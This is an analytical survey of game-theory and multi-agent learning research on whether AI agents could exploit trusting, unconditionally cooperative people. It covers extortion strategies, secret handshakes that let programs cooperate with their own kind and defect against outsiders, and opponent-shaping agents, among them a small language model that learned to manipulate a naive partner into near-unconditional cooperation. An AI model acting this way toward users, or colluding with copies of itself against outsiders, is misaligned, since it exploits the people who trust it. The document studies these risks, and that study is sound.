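Many things would count as unconditional cooperators under some description, and most of us feel no duty to cooperate in return. Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and make you so ill that you had to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but you know that it almost certainly won't. If we treat this as the virus's "choice", you and the virus are formally in a prisoner's dilemma in which it always cooperates,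 and you could cooperate in return by going out and spreading it. Nobody would think of infecting friends to repay a virus for not mutating.

The example is convincing about viruses for two separate reasons. A virus cannot respond to what you do, so you lose nothing by defecting, and hardly anyone cares what happens to it. A person who trusts an AI agent completely may also not respond to what the agent does, but people certainly care what happens to that person. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They write that if people cared about viruses nearly as much as about their friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. If a virus could predict its host's behaviour and act on the prediction, negotiating with it might make sense. They add that both points apply far more to human beings than to viruses.

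An agent would not exploit AllC if it cared enough about AllC's points. Suppose it values each of them at a fraction w of its own. Cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if w is above two thirds. In a donation game with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, w only has to be above one fifth. An agent with only a little concern for people would therefore refuse to exploit them when they stood to lose much more than it could gain, but not when the gain and the loss were close. Whether PrudentBot is right to defect depends on the stakes and on how much weight it should give to its partner's losses.

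Real people may not be CooperateBots. A customer who would never knowingly deal with a swindler does, in principle, defect against DefectBot, so PrudentBot would have reason to cooperate with that customer. But a customer who can't tell honest agents from dishonest ones will cooperate with both, however strict their principles. Poor information may therefore expose people to exploitation by programs like PrudentBot more often than excessive generosity does.

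The theorems don't show that any of this will happen in practice. They assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and even programs that limit their proof search may need impossibly long computations. Barasz and colleagues see no direct implications for dealings between people, who read each other far less well than these programs do. Dealings between a person and an AI agent would be more lopsided, because the person has no source code to show and cannot search the agent's code for proofs.

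### Recognition by tag

An easier way to recognise one's own kind is a tag, which is any public or secret label that a player checks before deciding how to treat a partner. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) shows how a tag would affect one of the strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered the year before.

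Extortioners are one kind of zero-determinant strategy. Adami and Hintze's example is another kind, which fixes the partner's average at 2 points a round, whatever the partner does. It cooperates with probability 0.99 after both players cooperated, 0.97 after only the partner defected, 0.02 after only it defected, and 0.01 after both defected. It therefore nearly always repeats its own last move, alternating between long stretches of cooperation and defection. The small differences between the four numbers control how long each stretch lasts.

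Against AllC, the zero-determinant player has a 1% chance each round of switching from cooperation to defection and a 2% chance of switching back, so its stretches of cooperation last 100 rounds on average and its stretches of defection last 50. It therefore cooperates two thirds of the time and earns about 3.67 points a round, while AllC earns 2. Against AllD, it has a 3% chance of switching to defection and a 1% chance of switching back, so it cooperates only a quarter of the time. AllD also averages exactly 2 points a round.

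The zero-determinant strategy has the same effect on other players who use it, which is why it fails. In a direct match it beats Pavlov by about 2.45 points to 2, but Pavlov players earn 3 from each other, while zero-determinant players earn 2. In Adami and Hintze's calculations, Pavlov drove zero-determinant players to extinction from every starting mixture. Simulations with 1,024 players gave much the same result.

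A tag removes this weakness. Players who carry it cooperate with each other and use the zero-determinant strategy on everyone else.

| Partner | Tagged player's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Another tagged player | 3 | 3 |
| AllC | 3.67 | 2 |
| Pavlov | 2.45 | 2 |
| AllD | 0.75 | 2 |

Tagged players now do better than AllC players in any mixture of the two. Against AllD they win only if they start above 20% of the population, because at a share x they average 3x + 0.75(1 − x), while AllD averages 2x + (1 − x). The same calculation for Pavlov gives a threshold of about 35%. If the rivals can also recognise one another and cooperate among themselves while defecting against tagged players, the threshold rises to 69%.

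The tag contributes more to this result than the zero-determinant strategy does. A player who cooperated with other tag-bearers and defected against everyone else would get 5 points a round against AllC, which would get 0. It would also earn as much against AllD as AllD players earn from each other, so it would need no minimum share of the population to beat them. The zero-determinant strategy is better against partners who retaliate. Against tit-for-tat, which always ends up with about the same score as its partner, a zero-determinant player gets 2 points a round and a constant defector gets 1.

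Adami and Hintze expect any advantage from recognition to be short-lived, because other players will imitate the tag. An AllC player who copied it would earn 3 points a round from tagged players instead of 2, and an AllD player who copied it would earn 5 at their expense. Tagged players would have to keep agreeing on new tags, much as hosts and parasites keep evolving new defences and new ways around them. Adami and Hintze base their forecast on this biological analogy and don't say how long a tag would last. An imitator would also have to discover the tag, which may be hard if it is secret and the victims don't know they are being exploited.

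### Handshakes that nobody designed

Players can also recognise each other by their opening moves. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes several strategies that do this. In a 2004 competition, a team from Southampton University entered a group of programs that identified one another through a fixed sequence of five to ten moves. Some then sacrificed their own points to raise the scores of other members, and all defected against outsiders. The team took the top three places.

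Li and colleagues built a similar group with a five-move opening and placed it on a grid where each player copied its most successful neighbour. Starting with a fifth of the grid, the group eliminated AllC within three to five generations. It also beat tit-for-tat, but more slowly, because its members first had to form clusters.

People had designed these handshakes, but Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) found in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* that training can produce them too. They pitted 164 strategies for the repeated game against each other, two at a time, in simulated populations of 2 to 14 players. In each step, every player played every other, then the simulation copied one player, favouring those with high scores, and removed another at random. The simulation repeated these steps until only one strategy was left.

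Three of the 164 strategies were small programs that Knight and colleagues trained for this contest. Training started from random variations and kept the programs that most often took over a population after starting as half of it. Two of the three developed a handshake, although the training did not require one. One cooperates twice and then defects (CCD), and after that cooperates only if its partner has made the same three moves. The other cooperates and then defects (CD), and two copies of it settle into cooperation after each defects once more. Both programs defected against nearly all the other strategies.

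The CCD program closely resembles Collective Strategy, a human-designed strategy with a CD handshake. Over ten rounds, two copies of Collective Strategy score 28 points each instead of 30, because both defect once to identify themselves. An AllC partner fails the handshake by cooperating in the second round, and scores 3 points to Collective Strategy's 48.

Handshakes were an excellent defence. In populations of 14, a strategy that was no better or worse than its rival would hold off a single newcomer about 93% of the time. The CCD program managed 99.7%, the CD program 99.5% and Collective Strategy 99.8%. These programs were less good at invading. As lone newcomers, the two trained programs ranked only 46th and 30th. The best invaders were programs trained before this study to score as many points as possible against a wide range of opponents.

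Those point-maximising programs had no apparent handshake and typically didn't defect first, so they would usually have cooperated with AllC, which never defects. Knight and colleagues suggest that the programs may have learned this restraint because some of their training opponents answered one or two defections by defecting for the rest of the match. The researchers attribute the handshakes in other programs to the training goal. Those programs were rewarded for taking over a population, and helping copies of themselves served that goal.

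Three programs are a small sample, and only two of them had a handshake, though all three had the same goal. The third was trained with a 1% rate of mistakes, which can spoil a handshake, but it was also a simpler program trained in a smaller population, so the mistakes may not explain the difference. The experiment shows that secret signals can arise from ordinary selection in programs with no more than 16 internal states, but not how often they would arise in larger systems with other goals.

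A program with a strict handshake also harms a wider range of people than PrudentBot does. PrudentBot cooperates with any partner that insists on fair treatment, so a person could in principle escape exploitation by being more careful. The handshake program defects against all outsiders, however careful they are, so being careful would limit a person's losses but wouldn't earn the program's cooperation.

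### One rule for insiders and another for outsiders

In the models so far, agents use a tag or handshake to switch between two fixed ways of playing. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the treatment of insiders and outsiders evolve separately, to explain why people often cooperate with strangers from their own group.

The game allows degrees of cooperation. Each player has an endowment. The first player transfers any part of it to the second, who receives double that amount and then makes a transfer in return on the same terms. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. Some rules are escalating, meaning that the player returns more than it received where possible, and others are de-escalating.

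When players met the same partners 100 times but groups didn't compete, cooperation arose and then collapsed. It collapsed because small random changes accumulated among the escalators, which allowed an invasion by players who gave more than a stingy partner had given but less than a generous one had. De-escalators then replaced these invaders. Competition between groups also failed to support cooperation when players met each partner only once, except under a narrow set of conditions.

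The combination worked much better than either alone. Under a wide range of conditions, players came to open generously and escalate with members of their own group, but to open with little and de-escalate with outsiders. Cooperative groups won more of the contests between groups, which kept cooperation within them from collapsing.

A one-off experiment with the Ngenika and Perepka people in Papua New Guinea matched this pattern. The odds that a first player would make a larger transfer were about six times as high when the partner came from the same group. Second players tended to escalate with insiders and de-escalate with outsiders. These results support the model, but they come from one pair of groups and cannot show how their habits evolved.

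An outsider who gives everything does badly under such rules, though not as badly as AllC does against a constant defector. Suppose each player starts with 1 and transfers are doubled. If the outsider transfers everything and a de-escalating partner sends back half of its own endowment, the outsider ends with 1 and the partner with 2.5. Two generous insiders would each end with 2.

The model includes no mechanism for learning who belongs to which group. Players simply know, and nobody can fake membership, so the imitators that worried Adami and Hintze never appear. The treatment of outsiders also evolved under weak selection pressure, because dealings with them contributed little to anyone's success. But if AI agents earned most of their income from people, their success would depend largely on how they treated outsiders.

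## What happens when humans and AI agents adapt separately?

In most of the models so far, exploiters and their victims belong to one population. They meet, compete with and copy each other, which limits what anyone can gain by exploiting others. People and AI agents are more like two populations. People mostly learn from other people, developers keep whatever worked for earlier agents, and an agent that exploits people may rarely have to deal with another agent like itself. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) makes the related argument that classical game theory fits dealings between people and AI badly because it gives every player the same kind of mind.

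### How a single population limits exploitation

When AllD players take over a population of AllC players, they have no one left to exploit and earn 1 point a round from each other.

An extortioner can keep its victims because it leaves them a reason to go on cooperating. The relationship it enforces, as set out by Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, is:

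extortioner's score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1)

The 1 is what each player gets from mutual defection, so the equation compares what the two players earn above that level. The extortion factor χ is greater than 1. (The χ in Stewart and Plotkin's equation for generous players was below 1.) If the partner cooperates in every round, the average scores are:

- Partner: (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ)
- Extortioner: (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ)

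When χ is 3, the partner gets about 1.91 points a round and the extortioner about 3.73. One strategy that achieves this cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and 0 after both defected. Against AllC, it cooperates in seven out of eleven rounds. As χ rises, the extortioner gets more, but never more than 4.33 points, and the partner's score falls towards 1, where cooperating is no longer worthwhile.

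Extortion still does badly within one population because, as Adami and Hintze show, extortioners earn only 1 point a round from each other. If extortioners with a χ of 3 enter an AllC population, their share stops growing at four ninths. Everyone then averages about 2.5 points a round, down from the 3 that AllC players earned before.

If the extortioners are AI agents that deal only with people, they never meet each other, so each earns 3.73 points from a fully cooperative person however common extortion becomes. Tagged players can also escape the limit by cooperating with each other, but two separate populations don't need a tag to escape it.

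The other limit, running out of victims, depends on whether people gain by changing their behaviour. The table shows average scores per round in a very long game.

| AI agent's strategy | Agent's score against an AllC person | AllC person's score | AllD person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Extortion with χ = 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If an agent always defects, people who learn from experience will stop cooperating, because they do better by defecting too, and the agent's score will fall from 5 to 1. Defecting against an extortioner, however, lowers a person's own score. Against people who can learn, an agent may therefore earn more in the end through extortion than through constant defection, even though extortion takes less from them.

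Press and Dyson simulated a partner that learns by making small changes to its strategy and keeping those that raise its own score. They paired it with an extortioner whose strategy stayed fixed, with a χ of 5. In all ten runs, each with different assumptions about which changes came most easily, the partner ended up giving the extortioner its highest possible score, about 3.94 points, while getting 1.59 itself.

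A partner who thinks about the extortioner's motives can instead refuse to cooperate, even though this hurts both of them, in the hope that the extortioner will lower its demands. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Refusal is futile if the extortioner has set its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, because it can no longer change its demands in response.

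### Does it pay to adapt slowly?

Once an extortioner's partners cooperate in every round, it could earn 5 points instead of 3.73 by switching from extortion to constant defection. The partners would then learn to defect too, and everyone would be back at 1 point. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) concluded in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that extortioners have to be stubborn to keep their gains, and that a population can be stubborn just by evolving slowly.

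In their model, each host plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its own group of symbionts, which are organisms that live inside it, and both species reproduce in proportion to their scores. When the two species evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they did better for a while because they adjusted quickly to their hosts. But in the long run the hosts evolved extortion, and in one set of simulations they took more than 90% of the surplus on average, roughly the split that a χ of 9 enforces.

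Biologists had already found that evolving slowly can be an advantage. When two species benefit each other, the slower-evolving one is likely to get the larger share, according to *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003). The name plays on the "Red Queen" effect, in which competing species have to keep evolving to hold their ground, like the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Bergstrom gives an example in the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002). Ants protect certain caterpillars from parasites, and the caterpillars feed the ants. If the caterpillars offer less food, some ants leave to look for something better, which pushes the caterpillars to offer more. But if the ants adapt too quickly, they learn to accept less before the caterpillars give way. In a book chapter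 with the same title as their article, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that a slowly evolving species can commit to threats because it cannot quickly change its behavior.

Both results seem to favour people if AI agents adapt faster than people do, but it isn't clear which side is slower. A developer may retrain its agents more often than people change their habits. Between releases, however, an agent's strategy may stay fixed while its users adjust to it daily. The agent is then in the position of Press and Dyson's extortioner, who gains when the other player adapts to a fixed strategy. A single model that serves many users also looks more like a host than a symbiont.

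Adapting slowly also helps a population only if it is committed to a demand. Agents may have to learn to treat people fairly if people insist on it and are slow to give up. But people who trust agents completely will lose for longer if they are slow to stop.

Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, found further limits to the advantage of adapting slowly. They studied two games. In the antagonistic game, one side's gain is the other's loss, as when a parasite evolves a way past its host's defences. In the mutually beneficial game, each side either insists on the larger share or accepts the smaller one. If only one side insists, it gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing, and if both accept, each gets k points.

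The table shows which population does better when one adapts faster, either because it is larger or because success more strongly affects which strategies spread within it.

| Game | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic | Faster | Faster |
| Mutually beneficial, k = 0.5 | Faster | Slower |
| Mutually beneficial, k = 1.5 | Slower | Faster |

Small changes in the strength of selection can have large long-run effects. In one calculation with 100 players on each side, Veller and colleagues raised the strength of selection in one population from 0.15 to 0.16. The ratio of time spent at that population's preferred outcome to time spent at the other's rose by 35% when k was 1.5 and fell by 30% when k was 0.8. Shorter generations and more frequent mutation had almost no long-run effect in the mutually beneficial game. By analogy, how strongly training rewards success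 might matter more than how often developers retrain their agents.

The short-run results probably apply better to people and AI than the long-run results, because even in small populations the mutually beneficial game took roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations to settle. No market is likely to stay the same for that long.

The effect of adaptation speed also depends on which game people and agents are playing. A customer and a sales agent dividing the gains from an honest deal are in the mutually beneficial game, where adapting slowly sometimes helps. If the agent hides a fee and the customer tries to spot it, they are in the antagonistic game, where adapting faster helps early on and later. Exploiting people who trust an agent is usually closer to hiding a fee, so if AI adapts faster than people do, the work on slow evolution gives little reason to expect their slowness to protect them.

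### Users who stop checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and AI developers as two populations that both adapt. It defines trust as checking less often, which saves users effort but leaves them open to exploitation. The exploiters are firms that sell unsafe products, not AI agents, but the users they exploit behave much like unconditional cooperators (AllC).

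In their main example, each user deals with one developer for ten rounds. A safe product is worth 4 points a round to the user, and an unsafe one costs the user 0.8. The developer gets 4 points whenever someone uses its product. Making the product safe costs the developer 0.5, while selling an unsafe one brings a fine of 0.1. There are five kinds of user:

- Blind adopters always use the product and never check it.
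- Tit-for-tat users check every round and stop using a product that proves unsafe.
- Trusting users do the same until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, and then check only a quarter of the time.
- Distrusting users begin like tit-for-tat users, but after three unsafe rounds in a row they stay away and check only a quarter of the time.
- Non-users never use the product.

Blind adopters are this model's unconditional cooperators. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 points a round from each of them, while a safe developer earns 3.5. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 points once from a user who checks and then nothing, an average of 0.39 a round. If everyone uses the product at first, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one only when more than about 89% of users are blind adopters.

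Users can reach that threshold without any outside push. When every developer is safe, checking lowers a user's payoff and brings no benefit, so blind adopters earn more and other users copy them. This gives unconditional trust a steady advantage here, whereas AllC could spread only by luck among tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes.

When users start to check again also depends on how many points they lose by checking. If they lose 0.1 points a round, a tit-for-tat user does better than a blind adopter once about 14% of developers are unsafe. If they lose 0.5 points, 69% of developers have to be unsafe. If they lose 1 point, checking every round is never better than blind adoption.

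Bashir and colleagues' simulations follow the same pattern. When the cost of checking was low, distrusting users became common and developers quickly became safe. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled as users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users grew careful again. At a cost of 1, blind adopters took over, developers exploited them, and users then abandoned the technology.

Exploitation limited itself in that last case, since developers ended up with no one to sell to. But the limit took effect late because, with these payoffs, a blind adopter does better than a non-user as long as more than one developer in six is safe.

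The limit fails completely if an unsafe product is still better than none. Suppose the user gains 2 points from it instead of losing 0.8. The user would prefer a safe product, worth 4, but would get nothing by leaving. Bashir and colleagues proved that a population made up entirely of unsafe developers and blind adopters is then stable, provided the fine is smaller than the cost of safety. As with extortion, the victims would lose more by leaving than they lose by being exploited. This case may describe many useful AI products better than the one in which an unsafe product leaves users worse off than having none.

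In this model, raising the fine above the 0.5 points that developers give up to be safe makes blind trust harmless, because developers then do better by being safe even if nobody checks. However, unsafe developers automatically pay the fine in the model. In practice, a regulator would have to detect unsafe products that users have not noticed. The 89% threshold also depends on the chosen payoffs and does not measure how many real users check.

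### AI agents in a human population

Several other models mix people and AI agents but let only the people adapt. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) added AI agents with fixed strategies to a population of simulated people who played the prisoner's dilemma once with each partner. Samaritan AI cooperates with everyone, while Discriminatory AI cooperates only with people it predicts will cooperate. The paper also considers a Malicious AI that defects against everyone.

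Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. A person who meets a Samaritan AI gets 1 point for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so people gain by exploiting it. With a Discriminatory AI, the person gets 1 point for cooperating and nothing for defecting. But Samaritan AI produced more cooperation when people paid little attention to differences in payoffs, because people sometimes copied it. Discriminatory AI did better when people responded strongly to payoffs. The published version of this work, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), adds that when people can tell humans from AI, there is more cooperation if they ignore how well the AI agents are doing.

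*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) studies groups of five. Each member can put a dollar into a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally. If r is 3, a contributor gets back only 60 cents of their own dollar, so a selfish player keeps the money even though everyone would gain if all contributed. Contributing pays for itself only if r is at least 5.

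Hintze and Adami replaced some members with AI agents and compared three policies. When the agents always contributed, the pool grew but people had no more reason to contribute. When people could control the agents around them, they made the agents contribute and kept their own money. Only the third policy, in which agents copied the person they were playing with, changed people's incentives. If two of a player's four neighbours are agents that copy the player, contributing puts three dollars into the pool instead of one, and it becomes profitable once r exceeds about 1.67. If all four neighbours copy the player, any r above 1 is enough.

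In these models, people exploit AI agents that cooperate unconditionally. Hintze and Adami describe a case where the reverse could happen, in which a company programs its self-driving cars to be especially accommodating to cars of the same brand, but they didn't simulate it.

The model closest to AI exploiting undemanding people uses the ultimatum game. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) separated the players who make offers from those who receive them, with 100 people in each role. Proposers offered either half of the sum or a tenth. Some receivers accepted either offer, while others accepted only half. The researchers then added AI agents that knew in advance what each receiver would accept. These agents offered half to receivers who insisted on it and a tenth to everyone else.

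Song and colleagues use the name Discriminatory AI for a proposer that offers less to people who ask for less. Booker and colleagues use the same name for an agent that defects against people who behave badly. Song's agent was meant to promote fairness, and in many cases it did. Receivers saw that demanding people earned more and copied them, so human proposers had to make fair offers too. AI proposers that offered half to everyone gave receivers no reason to become more demanding. When people responded very strongly to payoffs, about eight discriminatory agents were enough to make fairness dominant, compared with about 58 AI receivers that rejected unfair offers.

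As with Danielson's reciprocal cooperators, however, the improvement depends on undemanding people getting less until they change, and they first have to find out that others are getting more. If an AI agent makes its offers privately, someone who receives a tenth may never learn that another customer got half. The figure of eight also makes the result look more reliable than it was. Across a wide range of payoffs and other settings, the discriminating agents made fairness almost universal in about 50% of cases, compared with about 88% for combinations of AI agents that always made or always demanded fair offers.

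None of these models includes an AI agent that is an exploiting reciprocator, but a simple calculation suggests what effect one would have. Suppose people are either AllC or reciprocators, and all of them cooperate with each other and earn 3 points a round. An exploiting agent recognises both types, so reciprocators earn 3 points from meeting it and AllC players earn nothing. If a reciprocator loses 0.3 points a round by checking its partners, it earns 2.7 points, while an AllC player earns 3 from everyone except the exploiting agents. AllC players do better than reciprocators as long as fewer than one in ten of their meetings is with an exploiting agent.

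A low level of exploitation could then persist, because people would lose more by avoiding it than by putting up with it. The exploiting agents would earn more than honest ones while any AllC players remained, and the same amount once no AllC players were left. People's growing caution would stop the exploiting agents' gains but would not drive them out.

### How far people resemble AllC

These calculations matter only if some people cooperate unconditionally with AI, and few seem to in laboratory games. *Algorithm exploitation* (Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which nearly 2,000 people played with either a human or an AI partner. Participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but they were less willing to cooperate with the AI partners and more willing to exploit them. A 2025 follow-up, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies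 across countries*, found that participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, while participants in Japan treated the two alike.

The findings of Karpus and colleagues count against the idea that people cooperate with AI unconditionally, as an AllC player would. But participants did expect AI to cooperate, which is less reassuring. Someone who expects an agent to cooperate has little reason to check its work, and that lack of checking is enough for the agent to exploit them. The experiments tested whether people would take advantage of a cooperative AI, not how long they would keep trusting one that had started to cheat.

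Experiments with extortioners address that question more directly. The people who held back cooperation from extortioners in the laboratory study by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski cared about more than raising their own scores, unlike the partner in Press and Dyson's simulation, which tried only to raise its own score. When a person refuses to cooperate with an extortioner whose χ is 3, the extortioner loses three points for each point the person gives up.

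Refusal could influence what a developer does next, even though it can't change a fixed strategy during the game. A developer who compared total earnings in that study would choose the generous strategy over the extortionate one, but could prefer the extortionate one after testing both on simulated partners that only pursued their own score.

Participants in these experiments also saw the result of each round, but someone who asks an agent to find the cheapest flight doesn't see a cheaper one that the agent ignored. That person might refuse an unfair split as firmly as the participants did and still behave like an AllC player towards the agent.

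## Would agents trained for reciprocity learn to exploit trusting partners?

An agent that learns from rewards adjusts to the partners it meets in training. How it later treats someone who always cooperates depends partly on whether any of those partners always cooperated too, and on how many points the agent lost finding that out.

### What the training partners teach

Suppose a developer rewards an agent for the points it scores in 200-round matches. The agent can cooperate throughout, or it can test for AllC as it did in the ten-round game. In the test, it defects once, cooperates once, and then exploits any partner who hasn't retaliated. If the partner retaliates, the agent cooperates once more and defects from then on only if the partner is still defecting.

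| Partner | Cooperating throughout | Testing the partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 600 | 998 | +398 |
| Tit-for-tat | 600 | 599 | −1 |
| Grim trigger | 600 | 202 | −398 |

If every training partner plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger, defecting to test a partner always loses points, so the agent learns not to defect first. It would then also cooperate with a partner that always cooperates (AllC). But no training partner keeps cooperating after a defection, so an agent that would exploit such a partner scores exactly as well in training as one that wouldn't.

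Most learning methods make some moves at random, and the agent learns from what follows. After a random defection against tit-for-tat, it does best to cooperate again at once and accept one round of retaliation. After a random defection against grim trigger, it does best to keep defecting, because cooperating again only loses more points. An agent that remembers one round will carry what it learned over to AllC, even if it never met an AllC player in training. After a random defection against AllC, it will return to cooperating if it trained with tit-for-tat, but will keep defecting if it trained with grim trigger.

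Adding AllC partners gives the agent a reason to test for them. If all the others play tit-for-tat, testing raises the agent's average score once more than one partner in 399 is AllC, compared with one in nineteen when matches last ten rounds. Grim trigger partners discourage testing, because the agent loses as much by testing one of them as it gains by finding one AllC partner. When they are present, testing raises the average score only if AllC partners outnumber them.

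A developer could discourage exploitation by adding enough training partners who never forgive a defection. This would work only as long as the agent had to defect to tell partners apart. An agent that could recognise trusting people from the way they write would cooperate with the unforgiving partners and exploit everyone else it safely could.

### The best strategies never defected first

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran the largest early test of training against many kinds of partner. They trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, many from the research literature. Most of the training imitated evolution. A program kept the ten best of 40 candidates, varied them to make new ones, and repeated this for 500 generations. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times,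 with matches of 200 rounds. Trained strategies took the top 11 places.

The best of the trained strategies never defected first. They won by cooperating with other cooperative strategies and quickly punishing those that defected. Harper and colleagues noted that training strategies to score points did not produce extortioners.

This looks reassuring for AllC, but one of the 11 strategies is simple enough to check by hand. It remembers one round, and it cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 0.5217 after only its partner defected, 0 after only it defected, and 0.121 after both defected.

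If neither player makes a mistake, this strategy and AllC cooperate in all 200 rounds and score 600 each. But if the strategy defects by accident in round 11, it defects again in round 12 because it has just defected against a cooperator. AllC keeps cooperating, so the strategy defects for the same reason in every remaining round. It finishes with 980 points and AllC with 30.

An accidental defection by AllC can have the same result. The strategy retaliates 48% of the time. When it does, AllC has already gone back to cooperating, and the strategy keeps defecting. Only another mistake can end the exploitation. Over a very long game with rare mistakes, the strategy exploits AllC in about 57% of rounds, averaging 4.14 points to AllC's 1.29. Pavlov does slightly less harm, averaging 4 points to AllC's 1.5.

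The agent probably learned the zero in the third position from its training partners. Playing against grim triggers would teach it, and so would playing against opponents that defected first and then tolerated retaliation. Playing against AllC could hardly have taught it, because an agent that never defects first doesn't discover that AllC can be exploited.

Tournament records confirm that the strategy behaves this way. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran 45,686 tournaments with strategies drawn from a pool of 195. In one tournament they describe in detail, the strategy came fourth. It defected against a cooperating partner in 14.5% of its rounds, and it never cooperated in the round after doing so. Two others in the top five never did either. Another of the top five, which Harper and colleagues had trained with mistakes in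 5% of moves, returned to cooperating after 39% of such rounds.

Mistakes also disrupt cooperation between two copies of the strategy. After one accidental defection, two copies take about 100 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, whereas two Pavlov players take two. In Glynatsi and Knight's tournaments, strategies that Harper and colleagues had trained took most of the top places when nobody made mistakes. They took none of the top 15 when mistakes were common but affected fewer than half of all moves.

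A developer who tested such an agent on trusting partners in matches without mistakes would see it cooperate every time. To reveal the exploitation, the developer would have to force the agent to defect once and then check whether it went back to cooperating.

### Agents that shape how their partners learn

The partners discussed so far follow fixed strategies. When both sides learn, an agent can also try to influence what its partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

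An ordinary, or naive, learner treats its partner's current strategy as fixed and looks for a change to its own that would raise its score. Two naive learners usually end up defecting, because defection is the better reply to almost any strategy that doesn't respond to what its partner does. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Before changing its strategy, a LOLA agent also estimates how the change would affect its partner's next step of learning, and how that step would affect the LOLA agent's score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the researchers' surprise when two LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat.

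LOLA needs a model of how its partner learns, and it anticipates only one step of that learning. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, removed both limits. An M-FOS agent plays many matches with a partner that learns between them, and it is trained to maximize its total score across all of them. It can therefore learn by trial and error to give up reward now to make its partner more useful later.

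An agent that can shape its partner's behavior may use that ability to exploit the partner, though it doesn't have to. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the method to a small language model, gemma-2-2b, which they trained to answer with a single letter for cooperate or defect. When two naive learners played each other, they ended up defecting and each earned 1 point a round. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round, almost the maximum, and the learner earned 0.10. The learner would have done better by defecting every time, but by the end of training it was cooperating almost unconditionally with a partner that nearly always defected.

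The shaper did this in stages. It cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of its remaining cooperation. It cut back faster when the partner started out more cooperative. Garcia Segura and colleagues suggest that the shaper had to encourage less cooperative partners for longer before it could exploit them.

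In another experiment, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation above its payoff for any other outcome. They left the naive learner's payoffs unchanged, but both players now cooperated in every run. The same method that had taught an agent to exploit its partner now taught it to lead its partner into cooperation.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of an agent that cooperates with its own kind while exploiting others. The system, DUOS, learns a rule for changing its strategy after each match, using only its own payoffs and both players' moves. In training, 40% of its partners were copies of itself, 40% were naive learners, 10% always cooperated (AllC) and 10% always defected (AllD).

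In the test, DUOS and its partner both started with random strategies and played 50 matches of 20 rounds.

| Partner | What happened by the end |
|---|---|
| Naive learner | The learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4% |
| Copy of DUOS | Both cooperated in 99.8% of rounds |

DUOS got this result from the naive learner by changing its strategy as the learner adapted. When DUOS played its final strategy from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS also cooperated with versions of itself from separate training runs, so it did not need an exact copy.

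By the end of the 50 matches, the naive learner was behaving much like an AllC player, although unlike one, it started at random and would have stopped cooperating if that raised its score. DUOS's training also directly rewarded exploiting AllC players, because its reward in matches with them was its own score, which is highest if it always defects.

The two halves of DUOS's behaviour correspond to two parts of its training. When DUOS played against a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues rewarded each copy with the average of both scores, so each had as much reason to raise the other's score as its own. In all other matches, they rewarded DUOS only for its own points.

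Standard M-FOS, which trained only against naive learners, had the second-lowest score of nine methods when paired with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Another version, trained increasingly against other M-FOS learners, came close to full mutual cooperation from the first match. Agents trained only to exploit learners may therefore fail to cooperate with each other, but training against both kinds of partner can produce agents that exploit naive learners and cooperate with each other.

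A developer could unintentionally recreate the DUOS mix by training agents to work in teams, with rewards for the team's results, and to sell to simulated customers, with rewards for revenue. Real customers might not respond like naive learners, though, since people in laboratory experiments refused to cooperate fully with extortioners.

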